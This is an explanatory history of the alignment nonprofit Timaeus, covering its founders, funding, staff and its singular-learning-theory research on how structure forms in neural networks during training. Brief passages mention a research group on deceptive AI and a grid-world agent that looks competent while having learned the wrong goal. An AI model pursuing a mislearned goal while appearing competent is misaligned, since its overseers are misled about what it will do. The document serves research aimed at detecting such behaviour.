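# Timaeus: its leadership, staff and research collaborators

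## What Timaeus is and how its founders came together, up to October 2023

Timaeus was a small nonprofit that worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with people's intentions, preferences and ethical principles. Its founders announced it in October 2023. They had taken up singular learning theory (SLT), a mathematical theory of learning that began in Japan, and hoped to use it to build tools for observing how abilities and values form in a neural network during training. Three of its leaders, Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden, are now on the founding team of Resolution, a larger alignment nonprofit. People from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute launched Resolution in June 2026 under the name Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*).

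The name comes from Plato's dialogue *Timaeus*, which matches the elements to the regular solids. The founders granted that Plato was wrong about the solids, but they liked the dialogue as an early case of mathematics applied to nature.

### Training, loss and singular learning theory

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters in many small steps, mostly in whatever direction lowers the loss, which measures how badly the network does on its training examples. The loss landscape is like terrain where each point is a possible setting of the parameters and the height is the loss there, so training moves mostly downhill.

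Classical statistics assumes that different parameter settings give different models, but this isn't true of neural networks. In a common type of network, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Murfet called such symmetries boring, since they come with the architecture. The more interesting freedom to change parameters without changing behaviour depends on the parameter values, because different ways of solving a problem leave different parameters free to move. Singular learning theory (SLT) is the theory of learning in models like these. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with students and collaborators over some twenty years.

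The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this slack. Murfet illustrates it with a case where the loss near one low point looks like the sum of the squares of ten parameters. Changing any of them raises the loss, so the minimum is a single point. Near another low point, the loss involves only eight of the ten, so the other two can move freely and the minimum is a flat two-dimensional sheet. In cases this simple, the LLC is half the number of squares, so it is 5 for the first point and 4 for the second. Real networks need a more general definition, but a lower LLC still means a simpler solution with more slack.

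Why would anyone want this number? Watanabe's theory uses it to predict which solution a Bayesian learner will favour. (A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every parameter setting and revises all of them as examples come in.) Leaving out smaller terms, the learner favours the region with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $L$ the loss and $\lambda$ the LLC. Say the eight-square solution has a loss 0.02 higher than the ten-square one. After 100 examples the extra loss costs it 2, while the lower LLC saves it about 4.6, so the simple solution wins. After 1,000 examples the cost is 20 and the saving about 6.9. The complex, accurate solution now wins, and somewhere in between the learner's probability has jumped from one to the other. SLT researchers call the jump a phase transition, a term from physics.

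Developmental interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal structure through the stages in which it forms. At the launch, the approach relied on the hypothesis that much of this structure forms in phase transitions. Researchers who could detect and locate these transitions could then follow a network's development one stage at a time, and might catch a dangerous capability as it formed.

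The argument had a gap because the theory describes a Bayesian learner, while engineers train large networks by stochastic gradient descent, and no theorem showed that the prediction also applied there. Murfet told Filan that the whole proposal was quite speculative in the middle of 2023. The founders wrote in their launch post that nobody yet knew how common phase transitions are in training, or whether they make a good target for alignment work. When a reader of the LessWrong copy asked whether anyone had established phase transitions in networks beyond toy size, Timaeus replied that nobody had for the Bayesian kind, though the group was reasonably confident that they exist.

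### How the idea reached alignment

Murfet came to SLT before he came to alignment. He was an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne who had spent decades on geometry and the mathematics of string theory, and then some years on logic. He began to take deep learning seriously as science because of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and an early paper by Hestness and colleagues on how performance improves predictably with scale. Looking for a way into deep learning through mathematics he already knew, he opened Watanabe's book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, decided it couldn't possibly be true, and put it away, but he later went back to it. As he remembers it, the field he then joined consisted of Watanabe, Watanabe's students and a few collaborators, mostly in Japan. One exception was Shaowei Lin, who had written a doctorate on the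 subject in the United States.

*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Wei, Murfet and colleagues, 2022) presented the theory in an IEEE journal on neural networks in December 2022. Susan Wei, the first of the paper's six authors, is a statistician who was then also at Melbourne.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a mathematician by background, emailed Murfet to ask whether SLT was relevant to alignment. Murfet missed the first email. Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, and Murfet replied that SLT wasn't relevant. The alignment writing that made sense to him as a mathematician, by theorists such as Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, seemed far from statistics.

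Murfet gave Filan two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that he had read Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, on the problem of controlling machines, and had considered it serious but not urgent because AI didn't work. He had since come to believe that AI was going to work, and Gietelink Oldenziel's questions made him consider the two beliefs together. The second was that he did mathematics to bring discoveries forward by years or decades, a motive that is much weaker if a machine will soon make the same discoveries in seconds for a few cents of electricity. He discussed this most with Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a former master's student who cared more about alignment than anyone else around him. By mid-2023 he had sketched how the phases of Bayesian learning might explain the growth of structure in networks, by analogy with developmental biology.

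That is a recollection from 2024, but the team's grant application from before the launch supports its account of who deserves credit. In the application, posted on Manifund, a funding platform for charitable projects, the team wrote that Murfet was the first to propose developmental interpretability, in a plan that grew out of seminars at metauni, an online learning community he founded. They credited Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel with being the first to explain SLT's potential value to alignment researchers, in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. MATS, a programme that trains people for alignment research, instead credits Hoogland on its website with developing the agenda. Murfet's own account is consistent with both versions. He told Filan that his ideas were preliminary, and that Gietelink Oldenziel, Hoogland, van Wingerden and several of his own students took them further.

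Much of that happened around a two-week summit in Berkeley that began on 19 June 2023. According to Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, the first week consisted of tutorials, which the host, the Topos Institute, streamed online. In *Singularities against the Singularity*, the organisers said they had designed this week for anyone with the equivalent of a technical undergraduate degree, and planned lectures on thermodynamics, catastrophe theory and algebraic geometry as well as SLT. In the second week, held in person, they planned to apply the theory to a toy model of superposition, a tiny network that stores more features than it has neurons. Murfet, Wei, Lin, Gietelink Oldenziel and Hoogland were all listed as speakers.

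The team counted about 140 participants online and 40 in person. Hoogland had told Filan about this odd mathematical theory at a conference some time earlier, and Filan had replied, in effect, that it was nice and Hoogland should follow his dreams. Filan was among the participants and took a week off for the lectures.

The agenda appeared on LessWrong on 12 July 2023, ten days after the summit, in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden wrote the post, and the same four were by then planning an organisation.

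### The founders and their first roles

Hoogland became executive director. He has a master's degree in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam, and told the physicist Steve Hsu that he finished it in 2021, unsure whether to go into physics or AI. In his student theses, he had already applied statistical physics to learning machines. He then spent a year on a health-tech startup he had cofounded, and left when he found he didn't care about it. He turned to alignment through MATS in the winter of 2022–23. According to MATS's profile *Jesse Hoogland*, he worked in the group on deceptive AI that Evan Hubinger mentored, and there became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He also worked as a research assistant in the lab of David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at Cambridge.

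Van Wingerden ran operations and finances. He has the same Amsterdam degree as Hoogland and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, handled strategy and outreach. Neither role was officially a research post, although both men's names were on the research agenda.

Murfet was the most senior of the four. He had published dozens of articles and had supervised master's and doctoral students, which none of the other three listed on their records. His formal position in the new organisation is less clear than theirs.

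### Launch, money and collaborators

In its launch post, Timaeus described itself as a remote-first group whose members met in online seminars, on a Discord server and at workshops. In the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, it said its main focus was research and research training, and argued that alignment was short of senior researchers and mentors. It proposed recruiting established scientists as one way to address the shortage. The founders hoped to pilot a course on mathematical methods in AI safety at Melbourne in late 2024.

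Timaeus received a modest grant of $142,000 through Manifund. The team had applied for funding for six months of work to find out whether developmental interpretability was viable. They planned to finish their analysis of the toy model of superposition, then analyze induction heads, components that help language models continue patterns they have already seen in a text. They also planned a confidential assessment of whether the research could speed up AI capabilities. Another charity, Ashgro, acted as fiscal sponsor. The founders said they could use a further $500,000, and would try to raise between $1 million and $5 million in the second quarter of 2024 if the research went well.

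Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch led the grant. Hubinger, who had mentored the executive director, was also one of Timaeus's two advisers. The other was David Dalrymple, an alignment researcher who goes by "Davidad". Timaeus therefore relied heavily on Hubinger's judgement, though the three other grantmakers had reached the same view of the project.

Timaeus had just finished a hiring round, and named Sai Niranjan and George Wang as its first research assistants. The list of collaborators was much longer than the list of staff. It had thirteen names, with a note that nobody on it was thereby endorsing the group's views:

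- From Melbourne came Wei and five doctoral students: Edmund Lau, Zhongtian Chen, Ben Gerraty, Rohan Hitchcock and Will Troiani, who was also at a university in Paris.
- Four worked at other institutions. Calin Lazaroiu was a mathematical physicist in Madrid and Bucharest, Simon Pepin Lehalleur a mathematician in Amsterdam and Tom Burns a neuroscientist at Brown University. Farrugia-Roberts had moved to Krueger's lab.
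- Liam Carroll, Jake Mendel and Zach Furman were independent AI safety researchers. Carroll had written *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* and its sequels, a series that explains Watanabe's main theorem to newcomers.

Nearly half the people on the list worked or studied at one university. Lau and Chen were also lead authors on the first two papers that Timaeus listed among the outputs it had contributed to. In October 2023 the research expertise was largely in Melbourne, and Timaeus added an organisation that could fund the research, publicise it and bring it into the alignment field.

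### Was Murfet a member of Timaeus at its launch?

The two versions of the launch post describe Murfet's role differently. The Effective Altruism Forum version lists him first in the core team, as Research Director. The LessWrong version lists a core team of three without Murfet, who appears below them as the mathematician who established the agenda to which Timaeus is "contributing".

The Effective Altruism Forum version is very probably older. It lists Mendel as an independent researcher, while the LessWrong version lists him at Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation. It also includes the 2024 fundraising target, which is missing from the LessWrong version, and it agrees with the grant application, in which the team counted "Prof. Daniel Murfet" as one of its four core members. Somebody seems to have revised the LessWrong post after publication, and Timaeus had the new wording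 in place by June 2024.

Neither version contains a reason for the change. The other edits offer a hint, though. All five Melbourne doctoral students are missing from the LessWrong list, and so are the planned Melbourne course and the mention of research training. Taken together, these edits remove most of what made Timaeus look like an extension of a university department. Murfet was a Melbourne employee at the time, and he or the university may have wanted a cleaner line between the two. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain everything, since Wei stayed on the list with her Melbourne affiliation. (Wang's name is missing too, but copies of the LessWrong version have lost some lines that consisted only of a link, so that gap means little.)

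The change of wording is weak evidence that Murfet's work changed. Under the LessWrong post, a reader asked what help the group needed besides money. The person who answered, almost certainly Murfet, had long experience of running an academic research group and was taking advice within the University of Melbourne. He called building a scientific institution "a next-level problem" and asked for introductions to people who had run distributed research groups. An outside collaborator would be unlikely to answer that way. The later notes to *Embryology of AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, also list both Hoogland and Murfet as founders of Timaeus.

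It is safe to call Murfet a founder and the source of the research agenda. It is uncertain whether he was Research Director from October 2023 until he left the university, which MATS's profile *Daniel Murfet (Dan)* dates to early 2025.

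## A small staff and a university group, October 2023 to the end of 2024

In its first progress update, in February 2024, Timaeus reported a team of six: three core members, two research assistants and one research lead. Hoogland and van Wingerden were core members. The third was almost certainly Gietelink Oldenziel, the other core member named in the LessWrong launch post. The research assistants were George Wang, from the first hiring round, and Zach Furman, listed in October as an independent collaborator. The update doesn't mention Sai Niranjan, the other assistant named at the launch, so it's unknown what position Niranjan held by then.

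Timaeus didn't name the research lead either. Murfet would suit the title, but the next sentence of the update describes his Melbourne group as a collaborator. His former student Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, who joined Timaeus in the first half of 2024, is perhaps more likely, although a preprint dated 4 February still lists Farrugia-Roberts as independent.

At the launch, the founders argued that the alignment field was short of senior researchers. Four months later they reported the same shortage inside Timaeus, which needed people who could set research directions and lead projects. Timaeus was also paying "well below standard rates within AI safety research". The staff accepted this because they believed in the mission, but the founders expected to lose excellent researchers in the long run because of the low pay. Timaeus had enough money to last until October.

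By the middle of 2024, two of the independent researchers had moved at least partly onto the staff. Farrugia-Roberts was affiliated with both Timaeus and Krueger's lab. Liam Carroll worked for Timaeus and the Gradient Institute, a Sydney nonprofit that advises companies and government on AI. Carroll's forum profile describes the post as jointly funded. Timaeus reported the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff in a new application to Manifund, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. It had raised $800,000 since October 2023, enough to last until 1 January 2025.

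Timaeus held another hiring round in July 2024. In the funding application it sought $670,000 for eight months of work, including money for two more research assistants. It budgeted $355,000 for the equivalent of 3.4 full-time researchers and assistants, or about $157,000 a year per post, and $145,000 for 1.8 core and support staff, or about $121,000 a year per post. These figures are costs, not salaries, but they suggest the leaders didn't plan to pay themselves more than their researchers.

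Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, supported the application. He praised how quickly Timaeus had assembled a strong team, but he hadn't evaluated the research in depth and was wary of elegant theories of deep learning that turn out to explain little. He also disclosed that he informally advised Timaeus and that Hoogland used FAR.AI's co-working space. Donors gave $80,680, about an eighth of the request, and Timaeus didn't attempt all four of the projects it had proposed. Other funders kept the organisation going. In *Timaeus in 2024*, a review published early the next year, Timaeus reported a team of eight and about $2.5 million for 2025.

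### Who wrote the joint papers

Hoogland described the division of work to Filan in October 2024, in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*. Murfet and his students worked mainly on the theory, while Timaeus ran experiments, tried to apply the methods to large models quickly, and handled outreach. In its first four months, its staff published a Python package for the group's methods and spoke at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Timaeus held a week-long conference in Oxford.

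That division took a year to emerge, as five joint papers show. Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced a way to estimate the LLC of a real network (*The Local Learning Coefficient*, 2023). Chen, Lau and colleagues looked for phase transitions in a very small network (*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, 2023). Furman and Lau tested the estimate on much larger networks (*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, 2024). Hoogland, Wang and colleagues used the estimate to divide the training of two transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, into stages (*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, 2024). Wang, Hoogland and colleagues applied it to individual parts of a transformer (*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, 2024).

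The table gives the authors of each paper's first version, with their affiliations at the time.

| Paper | First version | Timaeus | University of Melbourne | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | August 2023 | – | Lau, Murfet, Wei | – |
| Chen and colleagues | October 2023 | – | Chen, Lau, Wei, Murfet | Mendel |
| Furman and Lau | February 2024 | Furman | Lau | – |
| Hoogland and colleagues | February 2024 | Hoogland, Wang | Wei, Murfet | Farrugia-Roberts, Carroll |
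| Wang and colleagues | October 2024 | Wang, Hoogland, van Wingerden, Furman | Murfet | – |

Timaeus said in the February update that the first two papers on its list were mostly or entirely finished before the launch. Going by the dates, these are the LLC paper and the toy-model paper. All but one of their authors were at Melbourne. A year later, Murfet was the only university author on the attention-head paper. Van Wingerden, whose job at the launch was operations and finances, was one of its three equal first authors.

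Lau, Murfet and Wei published the original LLC paper in August 2023 under the title *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*. Wang joined the project later. The group then merged the paper with Furman and Lau's and rewrote the result, so the September 2024 version has five authors, two of them at Timaeus, and gives Wei's affiliation as Monash University. Later writers tend to cite the merged paper. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes its explanation of the LLC from that version. A reader who sees only the merged paper could credit Timaeus with part of a method that three Melbourne researchers had published before Timaeus existed.

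*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, a later version of the paper on stages, gives a more detailed record of who did what. Murfet had the original idea of using the LLC to divide training into stages, and coordinated the project. Wang led the coding and experiments on the language model, and Hoogland led them on a second model trained to do linear regression. Farrugia-Roberts led the writing of the later text, Carroll assisted with the regression experiments, and Wei advised on the assumptions behind the estimates. The university provided the direction, and Timaeus did most of the experimental work. The independent researchers had some funding of their own. Private individuals had sponsored part of Farrugia-Roberts's work, and Lightspeed Grants had supported Carroll's.

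### How to estimate the LLC

The LLC has an exact definition in terms of volume. Take a trained network with parameters $w^*$, and consider all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within some small amount $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. In the simplest case, the volume $V$ of this set shrinks as a power of $\epsilon$:

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. With two parameters and a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, it is 1. With a loss of $w_1^2 w_2^4$, it is only 1/4, because the valley floor is so flat that a large volume remains even for a very small $\epsilon$. Informally, the LLC is the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters well enough to halve an already small error.

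Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues estimate the exponent by sampling:

1. Start at the trained parameters $w^*$.
2. Take many small random steps. Each step combines a push downhill on the loss, a pull back towards $w^*$ and some random noise. To save computation, each push uses only a small batch of the training examples.
3. Record the loss $L_n$ at the points visited, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and take the average.
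4. Subtract the loss of the trained model itself.
5. Multiply the difference by $n/\log n$, using the natural logarithm.

In symbols,

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = \frac{n}{\log n}\left(\text{average of } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

Suppose a model has 10,000 training examples and a loss of 1.500, and the average loss over the sampled points is 1.520. The multiplier is 10,000 divided by its natural logarithm (about 9.21), or about 1,086. Multiplying this by the 0.020 gap in loss gives an estimated LLC of about 21.7. If the same random steps had raised the loss by only 0.010, the estimate would be about 10.9, and the model would be simpler in this sense.

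The multiplier comes from $nL + \lambda\log n$, the formula that predicts which solution a Bayesian learner will favour. Watanabe showed that if the sampler gives the loss a particular weight, the average of $n$ times the loss matches this quantity, apart from smaller terms. Subtracting $nL$ and dividing by $\log n$ then leaves $\lambda$.

### Is the estimate accurate?

With small batches in the second step, the sampler's estimates are no longer mathematically guaranteed to be unbiased, so the researchers had to check them by experiment. According to Furman and Lau, the 2023 paper had recovered the true value only in toy models with two parameters. It had also shown that repeated runs agree in networks of about 2 million parameters, but this agreement doesn't establish that the estimates were correct.

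Furman and Lau therefore turned to deep linear networks. These lack the nonlinear steps of ordinary networks, so however many layers they have, the output is the input multiplied by a single matrix. Their loss landscapes are still complicated, and Aoyagi had recently worked out their exact learning coefficients. Furman and Lau generated many such networks at random, with up to 100 million parameters, and their estimates closely followed the exact values. On a small nonlinear network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons each, their estimates agreed almost perfectly with those from an older, slower method that uses all the data at every step.

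The match is impressive but covers only a special case. Aoyagi's values are for the simplest of a network's best solutions, while Furman and Lau measured a randomly chosen one. They expected the two values to be close but weren't sure. For ordinary deep networks, there are no exact values to compare with. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee their estimates for transformers were accurate, but they had reason to trust the order, so a part with a higher estimate probably has a higher LLC.

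Comparisons between similar models can still be useful. In the merged paper, Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Most runs reached zero training loss, but their LLC estimates differed, and the settings that gave lower estimates also gave higher accuracy on new images. The choice of sampler matters too. In *From Global to Local* (2025), a later comparison on deep linear networks, samplers that adjust the step size for each parameter generally did better, although the advantage was less clear in the smallest networks.

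### From a toy model to a language model

The toy model of superposition suited a search for phase transitions because it is small enough for exact calculation. In the version that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, the network has to represent six features in two dimensions, which it does by arranging them as the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon, which leaves one feature out, has a loss of about 0.069 and an LLC of 7. A hexagon has a lower loss, about 0.048, and a higher LLC, 8.5, because the sixth corner constrains three more parameters and each adds 0.5 to the LLC.

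The team used sampling to confirm the main jump between arrangements that SLT predicts for a Bayesian learner. They then trained the network in the ordinary way and found that the estimated LLC rose each time the loss suddenly dropped, a pattern they called "opposing staircases".

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues applied the method to a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They estimated the LLC at many points during training and drew a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, which gave five stages. To test whether the stages were meaningful, they then measured what the model could do and which internal parts it had formed. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, and attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens.

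| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What the model acquired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Heads that look at the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text |
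| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | Nothing significant found |

The second model gives a better reason to track the LLC as well as the loss. It had about 50,000 parameters and learned to fit a line to examples in its input. During its third and fourth stages, the loss fell by only 0.12 in total, so a researcher watching the loss alone might have concluded that little was changing, but the estimated LLC fell by about 56. Many of the weights in the model's normalisation layers went to zero over the same period, which may explain part of the fall in the LLC.

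### Are the stages phase transitions?

The original agenda relied on phase transitions, and critics doubted that these results showed any. One sceptical reader of the launch post had already pointed out that a loss curve can drop suddenly for ordinary reasons. If an ability needs two components and neither is much use alone, the network will learn both slowly at first, then quickly once each makes the other useful. The loss curve then looks like a phase transition even though the network hasn't jumped from one solution to another in SLT's sense.

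The group replied that people use "phase transition" for two different things. A Bayesian phase transition is the jump in probabilities that SLT defines exactly. A dynamical transition happens during training, when the network lingers near one critical point (a place where the landscape is level) and then moves near another. Chen and colleagues conjectured that a Bayesian transition underlies a dynamical one. The group argued that researchers could test this by estimating the LLC. If the later solution has a lower loss and a higher LLC, a Bayesian learner should switch to it once it has seen enough examples.

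This reply works better for the toy model than for the language model. In *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a companion post to the paper on stages, the researchers wrote that the training of realistic models isn't a series of paths between isolated critical points. The loss doesn't pass through a series of plateaus, and the slope never comes close to zero. They also acknowledged a "slight sleight of hand", since the theory behind the LLC estimate assumes a critical point and they were using the estimate throughout training. Their working hypothesis was that at each stage boundary the model is at a critical point for some part of the data.

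LM3 is particularly hard to explain with this formula because both the loss and the LLC fell. The formula therefore favours the later solution however many examples there are, so a Bayesian learner would never switch to it from the earlier one. The same is true of the third and fourth stages of the regression model. The researchers called a full theoretical account of such stages an open problem.

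In February 2024, Timaeus began calling the transitions it had found "developmental stages", a term it took from developmental biologists. It wrote that the transitions were consistent with the Bayesian kind but weren't necessarily fast when measured in training steps. In its Manifund application a few months later, it said that larger models don't go through the same kind of sharp transitions as small ones. The claims in one paper also softened. An earlier version had "Drives" in its title, but the journal version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, drops the word and describes the finding as "suggestive evidence" of a link. The old term still appears elsewhere, for example in *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians.

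Timaeus kept the theory after dropping the term. It wrote in the Manifund application that SLT applies to developmental stages too, and in the companion post the researchers counted the stages' existence as confirming a major prediction of SLT. That claim goes further than the evidence, which is that in two small models the LLC curve levels off at moments that mostly coincide with changes in what the model can do. The team found similar divisions when they repeated the training with different random seeds, so the stages aren't an accident of one run. But the critics' explanation fits the language model too. A model can't learn longer sequences until it uses the positions of words, and its induction heads rely on the previous-token heads, so those abilities would arrive in that order whether or not SLT governs the process.

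### From whole models to attention heads

An LLC for a whole network can show that something has changed, but not where. In the attention-head paper, Wang and colleagues introduced two refinements. The first disturbs only one head and holds the rest of the network fixed, which gives the complexity of that head. The second measures the loss on a different kind of text, such as computer code.

They tried this on the same kind of small language model. When they plotted each head's LLC over the course of training, the curves fell into groups that matched the heads' functions. In the second layer, heads that had memorised many common phrases had high values, while heads that followed a simple rule, such as matching brackets, had low ones. Two induction heads looked nearly identical on ordinary text but differed on code. The team then disabled each head in turn to see which predictions got worse,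 and found that the head with the higher value on code was more involved in predicting punctuation and special characters.

The measurements also led the team to a mechanism they hadn't known about, in which heads in both layers combine to predict more complicated patterns, such as nested brackets and quotation marks. The team relied heavily on other techniques to confirm it, and Hoogland told Filan that they still didn't fully understand the model.

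By the end of 2024 Timaeus had extended LLC estimation to models with billions of parameters. Its staff found that a few hundred samples often gave consistent results, although they had feared that larger models would need impossibly many.

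## Growth, new roles and moves between institutions, 2025 to May 2026

In early 2025 Murfet gave up a tenured post at the University of Melbourne to become Timaeus's Director of Research. He wrote in his MATS profile that he had left academia to direct research on AI safety.

Until then, Murfet had guided Timaeus's research as a professor at Melbourne. Now Timaeus employed him, and its connection to Melbourne was mostly through younger researchers he had worked with there. Of the five Melbourne doctoral students listed as collaborators at the launch, three wrote papers with Timaeus's leaders in 2025, according to *Latest News*, Timaeus's dated list of its papers and events. Zhongtian Chen and Will Troiani wrote theirs with Murfet, and Rohan Hitchcock wrote one with Hoogland. A fourth, Edmund Lau, also wrote with Timaeus's leaders that year, while working in a new government job.

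### Staff, money and job titles

Timaeus had about $2.5 million for 2025 and planned to grow from eight people to as many as twelve. That January it advertised full-time posts for a research lead, two research scientists and a research engineer, which would have brought it to twelve. Salaries ranged from $70,000 to $140,000. The lead would design new research directions and mentor the other researchers, work for which Timaeus had been short of people a year earlier.

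Van Wingerden was still Director of Operations and Finances in that advert. On 22 May Timaeus advertised for a Director of Operations. By August, when it was looking for another research engineer, he was Director of Engineering and the new engineer would report to him. The most likely explanation is that Timaeus wanted somebody to take over operations so that Van Wingerden could work on engineering full time.

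Marco Cozzi may have got the operations job, but Cozzi's role and starting date are undocumented. In June 2026 Sequent, as Resolution was then called, named Cozzi as one of three founding members from Timaeus besides Murfet, but gave no job title or joining date. The main papers from this period don't list Cozzi as an author, which is weak evidence of a post outside research.

In January 2025 Timaeus expected to settle in either Berkeley or London. By August it planned offices in both cities and in Melbourne, probably because of Murfet's arrival. By January 2026 it had hubs in all three cities, although people could still work remotely.

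The posts Timaeus advertised that month were less secure than those of the year before, which had been salaried with five weeks' holiday. The new ones were hourly contracts, each dependent on a specific grant lasting six months to a year, and Timaeus couldn't promise anything longer until it had more funding. They paid $50 to $100 an hour, or $104,000 to $208,000 over a full working year of 2,080 hours. That included a premium of about 30% to make up for the lack of benefits. The underlying salary band had risen a little, to between $80,000 and $160,000.

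Timaeus probably came close to its target of twelve people. Between October 2025 and January 2026, at least eleven people listed Timaeus as their affiliation on a paper or held one of its director posts. Around the middle of 2026, its page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models, listed fifteen team members, but these can include outside collaborators.

### The newer researchers

Garrett Baker was at Timaeus by April 2025, when Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure called susceptibility in *Structural Inference*. It estimates how part of a network would respond to a small change in the training data. They calculate it by taking random steps around the trained parameters, as in estimating the LLC, because retraining the network for every change would take far too long. If disturbing an attention head tends to raise the loss on a particular token along with the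 loss on text in general, the head probably helps to predict that token. If the token's loss tends to fall as the general loss rises, the head seems to suppress that token. In a two-layer language model, these measurements separated the heads involved in induction from the others.

Andrew Gordon and William Snell had joined by January 2026. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues measured susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in a model with 14 million parameters and sorted them into 510 clusters. One cluster consists of commas in lists of email addresses, and another of the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions. Half the clusters matched features that a more established method, the sparse autoencoder, had found in a somewhat larger model. This is decent evidence that the clusters are real, but the unmatched half could be discoveries or noise.

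The group was also trying to use the measure in reverse, choosing training data to produce a desired structure. In *Patterning* (2026), giving some training examples more weight than others made a small language model form its induction circuit earlier or later.

Chris Elliott and David Quarel also listed Timaeus as their affiliation. With Urdshals, Murfet and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, they extended SLT to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), they replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the reward a system earns and the most it could earn. They proved that the LLC has the same role for regret as for loss, so a Bayesian learner should move from simple strategies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

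Their test used an agent that looks for cheese in a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agent first learned to move up or left at random, then to head for the corner by way of the cheese if possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each change the regret dropped and the estimated LLC rose. An agent whose training ended in the second phase would look competent whenever the cheese was near the corner, despite having learned the wrong thing. The experiment doesn't establish that large systems go through similar phases.

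Timaeus lists *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) among its own papers, although Jin Hwa Lee was a collaborator at University College London. Of the other three authors, Matthew Smith was independent, Maxwell Adam gave both Melbourne and Timaeus as addresses, and Hoogland was at Timaeus. The paper examines how much one training example helps a network with another. Standard methods give a single answer for the whole of training, but in a toy network that learned facts about animals and plants, the effect reversed during training. The dog example helped the network with the sparrow while it was learning to tell animals from plants, then hindered it with the sparrow once it was learning to tell mammals from birds. The team found the same reversals when they retrained the network without the example.

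### Compression and the LLC

Einar Urdshals was first author of *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), the paper most closely connected with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It examines whether the LLC predicts how far a language model can be compressed before its performance gets noticeably worse. Urdshals led the experiments, Lau developed the theory and Murfet led the project. Hoogland worked on the analysis and writing, and van Wingerden ran the first searches for good sampler settings and managed the computing infrastructure.

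One way to compress a model is to store each parameter less precisely. This amounts to laying a grid over the space of parameters and moving the model to a nearby grid point. Say the grid has spacing $h$ and the model has $d$ parameters, so each cell of the grid has volume $h^d$. By the definition of the LLC, the settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the trained model's fill a volume of roughly $\epsilon^\lambda$. Requiring that the cell be no larger than this region gives

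$$h^d \approx \epsilon^\lambda, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \log_2 \frac{1}{h} \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon},$$

where $b$ is the number of bits needed for each parameter. Take two parameters and a tolerance of 1/256. With a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, whose LLC is 1, each parameter needs about 4 bits. With $w_1^2 w_2^4$, whose LLC is 1/4, each needs about 1.

This argument is informal, since a cell can have a small volume and still stick out of the region. In the paper, Lau and the others also proved a theorem about a related problem, in which a sender transmits $n$ examples by first describing a model and then using it to encode them. They showed that some code of this kind exceeds the ideal length by only about $\lambda \log n$. In classical statistics the excess is $\frac{d}{2}\log n$, so a network with a low LLC can allow a much shorter message than its number of parameters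 suggests.

For the experiments, the team used Pythia, a family of language models that all learned from the same data in the same order. They tested models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using copies saved between steps 2,000 and 90,000 of training:

1. They estimated the LLC of each copy. For the largest model, a single estimate took about three and a half hours on one high-end graphics processor.
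2. They rounded every parameter to the nearest of a limited number of evenly spaced values, and cut off extreme parameters at whatever limit did the least damage.
3. They looked for the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss to 0.5. The loss curves bend at about that point.
4. They plotted this number against the estimated LLC.

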